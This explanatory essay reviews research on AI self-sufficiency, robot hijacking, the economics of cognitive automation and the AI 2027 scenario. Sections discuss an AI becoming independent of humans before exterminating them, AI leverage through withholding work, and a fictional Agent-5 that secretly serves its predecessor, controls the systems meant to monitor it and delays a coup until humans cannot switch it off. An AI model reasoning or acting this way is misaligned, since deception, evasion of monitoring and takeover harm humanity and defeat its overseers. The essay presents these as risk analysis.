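In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a separate RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. A criminal, a state or a rogue AI that found a weakness common to many robots could send malicious instructions to all of them. If the attacker also had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can, each robot could carry out its instructions intelligently without a human operator. They also warn that if Chinese firms came to supply most of America's robots, China might be able to use them for large-scale spying and sabotage.

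Vermeer and colleagues describe hijacked cars that block roads or cause collisions, drones that stalk people, and humanoids that threaten people in their homes. On a larger scale, they describe a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which would endanger a million people and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping. Recovery could be slow if robots had already taken over much of the repair work, because too few trained people might be left to do it.

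The warning depends heavily on what counts as a robot. The paper's "millions" include self-driving vehicles, drones, and household and business robots, and the estimate comes from market data on robots, vehicles and drone sales. Nobody has shown how many of these machines an attacker could take over. Very few are humanoid, since manufacturers make far more drones.

A software update can change how a robot uses its body, but not the body itself. Vermeer and colleagues similarly say that a hacked Roomba could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Their worst case requires robots that move easily, handle objects skilfully and have enough computing power to run an AGI on board. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive, and most of today's millions of robots don't meet these requirements. An AI running elsewhere could still control a less capable robot, but people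 could stop the robot by cutting the connection, if they were willing to lose whatever else depended on the network.

Even a large hijacked fleet would be more useful for seizing power than for keeping an AI running. Most cars and drones need people to charge, refuel or repair them, so the fleet would shrink within days or weeks if people stopped. Capable humanoids could do some of that work themselves, which is one reason general-purpose robots would be more dangerous in an attacker's hands.

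The paper suggests that governments could make hijacking harder by allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station, blocking wireless signals from unauthorised sources, and giving each machine only the abilities its job requires. The last measure conflicts with the main commercial attraction of humanoids, that one machine could do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues doubt that governments could broadly restrict what robots can do without economic cost, but they want governments to start on the rules now, while designs are still cheap to change. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) likewise consider the existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles insufficient for AI systems that can act in the physical world.

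## Self-sufficient AI and how many people it would still need

A hijacked fleet of robots would eventually stop working if people stopped charging and repairing it, and so would the data centres it depends on if people stopped maintaining them. Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep running and copying itself indefinitely without those people. In her January 2026 post, she counts the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry as part of such an AI population. People were arguing about whether existing models already counted as AGI, and she wanted a milestone that was more concrete and harder to water down.

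### What self-sufficiency demands

To avoid powering down, the AI systems would need robots to constantly repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings around the chips. They could make their first extra copies without new hardware by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more fitted on the same chips. Cotra expects the gains from compression to run out. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and build new power sources and buildings for the chips. Over longer periods, the AI systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

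Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, divides self-sufficiency into 21 technologies, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and sensing. He concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current technology levels, and that human help could shorten this considerably. The estimate is weak evidence because he got it by asking chatbots to rate the difficulty of each technology, and the highest rating on the scale he gave them meant a problem that might take over a century.

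Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, because capable AI would still not meet it if people kept doing the physical work themselves. She likes this because it brings out disagreements about how quickly industry would adopt capable AI. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and could buy or build replacements for slow suppliers. Her argument is convincing for chip design, but less so for mines and power grids, which face much heavier regulation and would be hard for an AI company to replace.

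According to Cotra, an AI would need to be self-sufficient to drive humans extinct but not to take over, because only extinction removes the people who keep the AI running. AI Impacts adds that an AI could not be confident of running its whole supply chain until it had tried, so killing everyone first would risk its own survival. AI Impacts still takes seriously the possibility that an AI would do so, since some humans commit murder-suicide.

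The requirement is a little weaker than Cotra's definition. An AI that inherited the world's warehouses, vehicles and solar panels could live off them for a while, so it would only have to become self-sufficient before they ran out. That plan would still be needlessly dangerous for the AI if it could wait for people to finish building the robots.

### Measuring dependence by taking people away

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by asking how much output a sector would lose if nobody could work in it:

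loss = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people)

She puts the loss at 100 per cent in every major sector today. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised farm output enormously, but without people they would stand idle. A sector reaches what she calls adequacy when the loss first falls below 100 per cent, meaning machines can produce something without people, however badly. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when the loss becomes negative, meaning output would rise if people left. Chess programs have already reached this point, since a human partner makes them play worse.

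Self-sufficiency roughly corresponds to adequacy in AI production, the chain that runs from power plants to finished chips. Suppose everyone died and chip output fell by 99 per cent, then held steady. The number of working chips would eventually settle at 1 per cent of what full output could support. The AI population would shrink drastically, but it would survive and could start growing again. However, if no machine could do one essential job, output would eventually fall to zero no matter how well machines did the others.

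### Two forecasts, forty years apart

Cotra's ten-year forecast means that AI would probably carry on if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. She wrote in January 2026 that AI might become self-sufficient within five years. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives less than a 10 per cent chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never arrives. Combined with his median of 50 years, these numbers imply a chance of at least 40 per cent that it arrives between 20 and 50 years from now, and 30 to 40 per cent that it arrives later.

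On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra said she expects AI to beat the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely, probably in the early 2030s. AI would then use human labour to build robots. Within perhaps a year or two, those robots would be running chip factories, doing the repairs and gathering raw materials. She says she is very uncertain about how hard the physical part will be.

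The physical stage accounts for much of her disagreement with Lee. If expert-beating AI arrived in 2032, her two years would end in 2034. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between prototype and mass production, so even if a good humanoid prototype also appeared in 2032, mass production would come between 2042 and 2052. His median is around 2076, which suggests he doesn't expect the prototype until the 2050s or 2060s.

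AI progress in 2026 has been faster than Cotra expected, but it is only weak evidence about this stage. In mid-August she scored her January predictions and wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was achieving her chosen tasks 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. She did not think this should automatically raise her odds for extreme milestones, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. They included playing video games, planning a party and solving olympiad mathematics. An AI can do all of them through a computer, so they don't test Lee's objections about bodies.

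### Brains, hands and wear

Cotra compares humanoids to self-driving cars, where she thinks the hard part was the driving software. She told 80,000 Hours that robotics is progressing quickly for the same reasons as other AI: larger models, more data and learning by imitation.

Lee also uses vehicles as examples, but to show how slowly working machines spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches at four miles an hour. They seemed to work so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from widespread. Lee suspects that reliability problems, maintenance labour and thin profits held them back. His other example is Waymo, which now has working self-driving software but still needs years to build up its fleet and get approvals.

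The Starship example is stronger evidence that a mediocre business grows slowly than that capable robots would spread slowly. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that there is much more incentive to automate a chip factory than lunch deliveries. Waymo is better evidence for Lee because its expansion has taken years despite large demand for taxis.

Lee's strongest point about bodies is that hands are hard for robots. Dancing is fairly easy for them because it is mostly a matter of physics, but picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that engineers have the sensors to record what a human hand feels, and without those recordings AI would have no touch data to learn from. Collier relayed a common reply that robots could make up for poorer touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar because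 their cameras are worse than eyes. Cotra asks whether $100 million would buy one excellent robot hand. If it would, the obstacle is price, which usually falls as production grows. If no amount of money could buy one, better software and bigger factories would not be enough.

Lee concedes that most tasks may not need a hand as good as a human's. If robots were cheap and reliable but clumsy, people could still get a lot of value from them by redesigning machines with bigger knobs. This helps most with new equipment, since a robot sent to mend an old power line has to deal with the fittings already on the pole.

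Wear is harder to design around. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Living tissue also heals, and he knows of no manufacturing method that lets steel and plastic do the same. He likens the problem to flight, since engineers can build an airliner but not a bird.

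Robots that can't heal can still sustain their population by repairing one another, as long as repairs don't take up all their time. Suppose each robot works for *L* days between breakdowns and each repair takes *r* robot-days of labour, including the labour of making the parts. The robots then use a fraction *r*/*L* of their working time on repairs. If they break down weekly and a repair takes one day, about 14 per cent of their labour goes on repairs. If a repair takes seven days, they can do nothing else, and if it takes longer, the population shrinks. Poor durability is therefore tolerable if repairs are quick, and better AI might make them quicker by diagnosing faults early or designing joints that are easy to swap. Lee accepts a version of this for small numbers, saying that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use robots that broke down every week and keep fixing or replacing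 them.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even perfect robots would need to know how to do the work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. So much of the work relies on tacit knowledge, which people have learned on the job and never written down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault. AI Impacts likewise argues that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. It notes that people still have to learn these skills, even though their hands are already good enough for the work.

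Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these jobs before any catastrophe, because automating them is profitable. She says AI may also get good enough at learning that it can pick up a job from textbooks and trial and error, though it would do the job badly at first. Lee questions the profit because he guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and employ people largely to fix things. Replacing those people might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, can supply. Collier adds that a shortage of trained workers is a recurring complaint when companies try to make chips in America.

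Cotra's answer gives AI companies a good reason to capture tacit knowledge, but they would still have to capture it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an earlier debate with Cotra in Asterisk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but often has to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits the pace. If he is right, AI would need years in working factories alongside the people it was replacing. Cotra's ten-year forecast allows for this, since it assumes that companies automate the physical work in parallel with the software.

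The need for practice might also give people a warning. AI Impacts argues that people would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid than to detect that it was lying about its aims. In comments on Understanding AI, Lee similarly argues that a secret robot factory would be hard to hide because it would need building permits, local officials would want to meet the boss, and workers would ask what they were making. Moving to a remote island would require building ports and an airport first. But this warning works only if the practice is unusual. If chip companies and utilities hand the work to AI for profit, an AI with hostile aims would get all the practice it needed without giving anyone reason to be suspicious.

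### Work that needs someone on the spot

Lee thinks much of the remaining human work is scattered across the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable or crawl under buildings to connect it. If a machine gets stuck at a mine in Chile, someone in Chile has to help. Gathering the necessary people in one place therefore wouldn't be enough, and robots that do 99 per cent of a job at a thousand sites may still need a thousand people nearby.

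Collier also argued that a company has good reason to automate chipmaking, but perhaps much less reason to automate the manufacture of an obscure valve that chipmaking depends on. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, and then broad training gave AI systems coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. If physical work goes the same way, nobody will need a separate business case for automating the production of each valve. But language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and no comparable record exists of people handling objects in mines and crawl spaces, so robots may have to collect much of that data themselves.

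Cotra also thinks AI might bypass such robots by directing laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines, much as in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. If it worked, his objections about hands, joints and remote mines would be much weaker, so Cotra's forecast doesn't depend entirely on humanoids.

### How many people must keep working

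Complete self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker milestones may be more useful for policy. She proposes counting how many people a given AI population still needs and asking whether those people must be experts. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

That number includes the few people who work inside a data centre and the many more who keep it supplied. One example is a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, powered by a gas-fired station.

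| Part of the chain | What AI can do over a network | What needs hands |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Detect a fault and move the work elsewhere | Remove the failed machine and fit a new one |
| Cooling | Adjust pumps and fans | Replace a seized pump, clear a blockage |
| Power station | Set the output, predict breakdowns | Inspect and replace worn turbine parts |
| Power lines | Reroute electricity around a fault | Repair fallen lines and damaged substations |
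| Fuel and deliveries | Plan routes, drive some vehicles | Mend pipelines, load and unload parts |
| New chips | Design them, adjust production settings | Service factory machines, mine and move materials |

AI Impacts estimates that the chips last five to seven years. If they last six, the data centre needs about 17,000 new ones a year, or 46 a day. A small team could install them, but making them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with a few specialised firms at each step. If deliveries stopped and the chips' ages were evenly spread, half would have failed after three years. An AI that accepted this decline could survive for some time with a small staff and a store of parts, but it would need the whole supply chain to grow. An estimate of how many people AI needs is therefore of little use unless it specifies the size of the AI population and the length of time.

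Cotra asked Lee whether AI might soon get by with about a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces, alongside millions of robots. Lee agrees that AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, though he hopes people would refuse. But he thinks AI would need tens of millions of people, though the number could be a few million or hundreds of millions. His estimate is about the same as Cotra's guess for how many people AI would need today. If both are right, earpieces would do more to make workers replaceable than to reduce the number needed. A specialist who refuses to service a lithography machine can stop production, but not if an AI can talk someone else through the job. The workers would also need food, housing and medical care, and more people would be needed to provide them.

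Cotra thinks the danger changes once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small group of willing or coerced helpers could then be enough. Cutting the number of people needed from 30 million to 3,000 in ten years would take about 13 halvings, or one every nine months. Nobody has measured whether the number is falling, or how fast.

Governments could try to keep the number of people AI needs high. Yamakawa notes that people might delay self-sufficiency to keep their bargaining power, although this could antagonise AI systems that have survival as a goal. One reader of Understanding AI proposes banning robots dexterous enough to do the repairs that only people can do now. Another would allow these robots if on-site operators control them, with at most ten robots per operator. Ten million repair robots would then need at least a million operators. The first reader objects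 that inspectors could recognise a dexterous robot more easily than they could detect a hidden wireless connection. A ban would be easier to enforce, but it would give up most of the robots' economic benefit.

### What would change their minds

Cotra would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years. Google DeepMind has shown robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, and she expects that ability to improve noticeably. She also wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, recording which jobs people do and which machines do at TSMC and in power generation, and to repeat this over time. If machines of any shape were not taking over more of those jobs, she would conclude that progress was slower than she had thought.

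Lee would move his forecast earlier if humanoids became cheaper, more capable, more numerous and easier to repair faster than he expects. He says a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Sales alone could mislead him, because robots bought for research or marketing don't replace workers. The share of existing jobs that humanoids take over is a better test, and if it kept growing, he could imagine it reaching 100 per cent after a decade or so. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would take it as evidence that people were still doing essential work that is hard for AI to take over.

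## How far AI could change the economy by cognitive work alone

If Lee is right about hands, joints and remote mines, people may have to keep doing physical work for decades, but AI could still take over everything else. Suppose AI did all cognitive work, in any quantity and at almost no cost, while robots stayed as they are today. People would still lay bricks, nurse patients and mend power lines. Published estimates suggest such a world could be anywhere from less than a fifth richer to more than ten times richer.

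### The scarce kind of work sets the limit

A building firm needs both plans and bricklayers. If AI supplied perfect plans for free, the firm would save on architects' fees, but it could still build only as many houses as its bricklayers had time for. Plans and bricklaying are complements, so the scarcer one limits output. Better plans might ease that limit somewhat by using prefabricated walls, which take less labour on site. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily firms can replace one kind of work with the other. If cognitive work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about *s* per cent more of it relative to physical work. At *s* = 0, they must use the two in fixed proportions. Above 1, they could in principle produce with only one of them.

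A constant-elasticity production function assumes that *s* stays the same whatever the quantities:

*Y* = [*a* × *C*^((*s* − 1)/*s*) + (1 − *a*) × *P*^((*s* − 1)/*s*)]^(*s*/(*s* − 1))

Here *Y* is output, *C* is cognitive work and *P* is all physical inputs. Each starts at 1, and *a* is the share of costs that goes to cognitive work at the start. When *s* is below 1, the power (*s* − 1)/*s* is negative, so the term containing *C* shrinks towards zero as cognitive work grows without limit. If physical inputs stay at 1, output can never exceed

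(1 − *a*)^(*s*/(*s* − 1))

When cognitive work makes up half of costs, this ceiling is about 1.2 times today's output at *s* = 0.2, 2 times at *s* = 0.5 and 16 times at *s* = 0.8.

The first increases in cognitive work produce most of the gain in output. At *s* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5, the function simplifies to *Y* = 1/(0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*). Ten times as much cognitive work raises output to 1.8 times its starting level, and further increases cannot raise it above 2 times that level.

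The ceiling for other cost shares follows from the same formula:

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent (about the share of software) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| One third | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| One half | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 95 per cent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

The choice of *s* therefore nearly determines the forecast. Two people who agree completely about what AI will be able to do could still differ thirteenfold about output if one thinks *s* is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 0.8. The right value probably also depends on how long firms have had to adjust. A factory that gets unlimited engineering advice has the same machines and staff the next day, but over ten years it can rebuild the production line.

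### An optimistic estimate for remote work

Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, estimates both the share of work that AI could take over and the elasticity. Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it classed about 34 per cent of them as work that people can do remotely. Most jobs mix remote tasks with tasks that must be done in person. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 per cent of occupations.

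Barnett then assumed that AI multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the people it displaces move to non-remote tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, which he considers pessimistic, US output roughly doubles. For a share of 34 per cent, the formula above caps output at 1.5 times its original level. The displaced workers account for most of the difference. They would enlarge the non-remote workforce by about a quarter, and near the ceiling output rises in proportion to physical inputs. At an elasticity of 10 there is no ceiling, and output grows more than tenfold. Barnett thinks the higher figure is more likely.

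His main evidence is the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers began working remotely, yet output fell by only about 9 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He fitted the production function to US data since 2008 and got an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact number. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones, most of which lay between 1 and 3. Correcting for publication bias suggested a value nearer 4.

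The pandemic is weak evidence for this purpose because accountants working from home did the same work as before, and hospitals and power stations still needed people on site. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the tasks that moved online were those best suited to it, and that heavy government spending was supporting output. Barnett allows that the share of remote tasks, rather than the elasticity, may be high. He thinks automation would have very large effects in either case, but the formula gives only a doubling of output if half of all work is remote and *s* is 0.5.

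The reply also argues that a high elasticity today may not last. In its example, an accounting firm uses mostly remote work and a bricklaying firm mostly physical work, but each needs some of both and can hardly swap one for the other. Customers can easily switch from bricklaying to accounting, so at first the economy as a whole seems very flexible, with an elasticity above 10. As remote work becomes abundant, customers buy more accounting, until accounting runs short of the physical work it needs and output stalls at about 2.3 times its starting level. The numbers in the example were chosen to produce this result, so it does not predict a stall at that level. But it shows why data from a small shift in remote work are not enough to determine what a thousandfold increase would do.

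### Weak links and the pace of growth

Most economists who expect slow growth base that view on tasks being complements. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these bottlenecks "weak links" and uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. It calculates that unlimited productivity in all cognitive tasks, which it takes to be a third of GDP, would raise output by only 18 per cent (the formula gives 19). *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a separate illustration by Charles Jones in which AI replaces cognitive labour worth half of all inputs and output rises by 19 per cent, which matches the ceiling for *s* = 0.2.

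Some of the evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. Computing power has grown enormously, but computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. This is what we would expect if computers and other inputs are complements, because the price of an abundant input then falls faster than firms find uses for it. Jones and Tonetti also rely on estimates of how easily firms swap machines for workers, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates cover capital and labour in general, so they are only indirect evidence about thinking and manual work.

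To see how fast automation might raise growth, Jones and Tonetti first reconstructed its past effect. Their model divides production into a fixed set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes the cheaper option, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even though machines would have kept getting better at the tasks they already did. An economy with brilliant software but unchanged robots would be in a similar position.

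Their measurements are less solid than their model. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated in past years, a step they call "heroic". ChatGPT estimated that 33 per cent of tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Halving the rate of automation would cut their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

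Jones and Tonetti then assume that new ideas speed up automation, which produces more ideas. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, yearly growth in income per person would rise from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 would be 13 per cent above the old trend, compared with 19 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's January draft. If the whole economy instead automated at the computer industry's pace, growth would start at 4.2 per cent and approach 10 per cent by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth in this fast case reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in a later version with an elasticity of 0.2.

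Whether growth runs away depends on the strength of the feedback. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, they approximate that strength as

Φ ≈ [yearly improvement of human labour + automation rate/(1 − *s*)] ÷ yearly growth of output

and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With *s* = 0.3, the historical pace gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1, while the computer industry's pace gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 4)/3, or about 2.

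In both projections, machines also take over physical tasks, so neither describes an economy in which robots stop improving. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to when such robots will arrive, so his forecast offers little support for the view that cognitive work alone would be enough.

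In a RAND simulation study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them and copy itself. He ran a growth model from 2025 to 2045 many times with varying assumptions. Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with a median of 2.6, and was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A steady lead of 3.8 points would only about double its relative output in 20 years, so a minority of runs with explosive growth probably raised the 3.6 figure. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

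These gains come from more than cognitive work, because Sytsma lets AI enter production as "robot labor". He also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems and that deployment goes smoothly. His result is closer to an upper bound on the possible gains from replacing human labor in general.

### Getting more out of the same hands

An intelligence explosion would raise the ceiling only if it made physical inputs more productive, because the formula already treats cognitive work as unlimited. If better science and engineering doubled what each bricklayer, machine and tonne of steel could produce, the ceiling would double too.

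AI could do some of this without better robots. It could redesign products so that workers need fewer steps to assemble them, schedule deliveries so that crews don't stand idle, or guide an untrained person through a repair. Forethought puts the potential gain from AI-directed human labour at about tenfold, far above the ceiling for low elasticities.

Research by AI could raise output further. Barnett notes that his production function assumes constant returns, so doubling every input doubles output. Historically, more people have also meant more inventions, which let everyone produce more from the same inputs. A huge population of AI researchers could have the same effect. Jones (2026), in slides for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes a scenario in which billions of virtual research assistants invent better chips, medical technologies and robots. If those robots worked, the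 assumption that robotics does not improve would no longer hold.

History gives some reason to doubt that AI would speed up economic growth. According to Conversable Economist, US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Some of those inventions also automated parts of research without raising that rate. But people remained the researchers throughout, and Sytsma suggests that this is partly why each technological era eventually ran into diminishing returns. AI that replaced human researchers would be new, so the steady 2 per cent is only moderate evidence about what would follow. GDP could also miss important gains. Conversable Economist suggests that extra decades of healthy life might matter more to people than anything AI does for GDP.

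### Laboratories, trials and building sites

New ideas still have to be tested and applied in the physical world. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made an early version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He treats intelligence as one input among several, and argues that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions such as clinical trials can limit what more intelligence can achieve. He still thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

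The production function also applies to research. If experiments account for half the cost of discovery and *s* is 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double research output. If *s* is 0.8, it could multiply output by up to 16. Yudkowsky and his critics are in effect arguing about this elasticity when they dispute how far reasoning can replace tests. The answer surely differs between fields. Mathematicians need almost no laboratory work, but a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to run for five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts the result.

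Running tests in parallel helps only up to a point, since each test needs equipment and technicians. Sytsma adds that even superintelligent researchers might find the remaining problems harder and might spend more effort coordinating as more researchers were added.

Construction also delays the benefits, since even a perfect design for a power station produces no electricity until people build the station. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building as a task that people may keep doing for decades. Even the supply of cognitive work depends on construction, because Barnett's thousandfold increase would mean tens of billions of digital workers, all of which need data centres and electricity. Builders and electricians would therefore need years to build the infrastructure for the formula's unlimited cognitive work. Damon Binder models how fast a fully automated economy could grow,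 with machines doing this work too.

### Why output is a poor measure of power

In Jones's illustration, AI does all cognitive work, including that of bankers, officials and military planners, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, the US economy grows that much in about nine years. GDP could therefore grow at an ordinary rate while people handed AI nearly all the decisions involved in running a country.

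Many ways of gaining power add nothing to economic output. An AI that stole money, broke into a rival's computers or persuaded soldiers to support a coup would transfer wealth or control, and the disruption might reduce GDP. Success in these actions depends on being better than an opponent, so a small advantage in cyber operations could matter a great deal politically without making the world noticeably richer.

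AI's earnings could also be misleading. If *s* is below 1, the share of income paid for cognitive work falls as that work becomes abundant, as computers' share did. AI might run every office and earn very little, while bricklayers and landowners grew rich. The low price of AI's work would reflect how plentiful it was, and would not show what AI could do by refusing to work.

Refusal could be devastating. In the example with *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, unlimited cognitive work at most doubles output, but cutting cognitive work to a tenth of its original level lowers output by 82 per cent. Anyone able to switch off the AI systems behind payments, logistics and power grids could therefore threaten losses far larger than the gains from those systems. People could limit the loss only if enough of them still knew how to do the work. Jones (2026) argues in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*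 that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its harms, because damaging one link can do great harm, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

Physical workers have the same power in the model, since output also collapses without them, but they could use it only through a mass strike that would hurt them too.

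## Robots in two written scenarios: AI 2027 and Android Dreams

People who do physical work can threaten an AI with a strike only while it needs them. In *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, AI hires these workers to build robots and then replaces them with the robots. In one of the two endings, it kills them in 2030. *Android Dreams* (2025) describes a slower change and is mostly about jobs and manufacturing. Its author, who has worked on AI for robots at Tesla's Optimus programme and the robotics company Dyna, predicts that AI-controlled robots will account for half of world GDP by 2045.

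### The order of events in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By autumn 2027, some of its staff suspect that their latest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of managers and officials votes on whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4's interests. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a system whose reasoning people can read.

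| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI writes code better than the best human engineers | Same |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives, and senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 | No superintelligence yet |
| February 2028 | Agent-5 continues to gain influence | The US and China announce special economic zones, and OpenBrain starts converting car factories |
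| April to May 2028 | Agent-5 gains near-complete autonomy by mid-year | Superintelligence arrives, and a month later new robots match human dexterity in most movements |
| Rest of 2028 | Factories in special economic zones reach a million robots a month by December | Planners expect a million robots a month by mid-year |
| 2029 | Robots and factories crowd the zones, so governments create more around the world | Robots become commonplace |
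| Early 2030 | The robot economy fills the older zones and large parts of the ocean | People begin settling the solar system around this time |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors | Drones assist a bloodless coup in China around this time |

In the race ending of AI 2027, AI gains decisive influence before most of the robots exist. Agent-5 gains this influence by giving excellent advice, trading political favours and controlling the systems that are supposed to monitor it. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The robot build-up results from this influence. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is developing terrifying drones and missiles, and China's own AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments then create zones where AI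 plans production and normal regulations don't apply.

In the slowdown ending, car factories instead start converting about two months before superintelligence arrives, because the AI systems available in February 2028 can design robots much faster than people can. A committee of executives and officials remains in charge of the AI throughout, so a large robot industry does not by itself cause a takeover. The robots work mostly in factories and on construction sites, although the Pentagon gets priority. Large AI systems in data centres steer them over the internet, and a robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller on-board AI that can handle most simple jobs.

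In both endings of AI 2027, the build-up begins with people working under AI direction, as Forethought expects. High salaries attract displaced workers to the special economic zones, where Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building a factory. In the slowdown ending, AI systems watch each factory worker through a camera and explain how to install each piece of equipment.

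In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the million robots made each month include self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly equipment as well as humanoids. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in the scenario's notes that many of the robots cannot move around and are in effect new kinds of machine tool. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones in 2025, so a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, would not be a record. The scenario's robots are extraordinary for their abilities rather than their number, and AI 2027 never specifies how many are humanoid.

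### What the AI waits for

At the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that humans still have more physical capability, including nuclear weapons, and could stop the AI permanently or set it back for a long time. Agent-5 also loses very little by waiting, because its long-term aim is to gather resources from space, and starting a few years later would reduce the total by only a tiny fraction.

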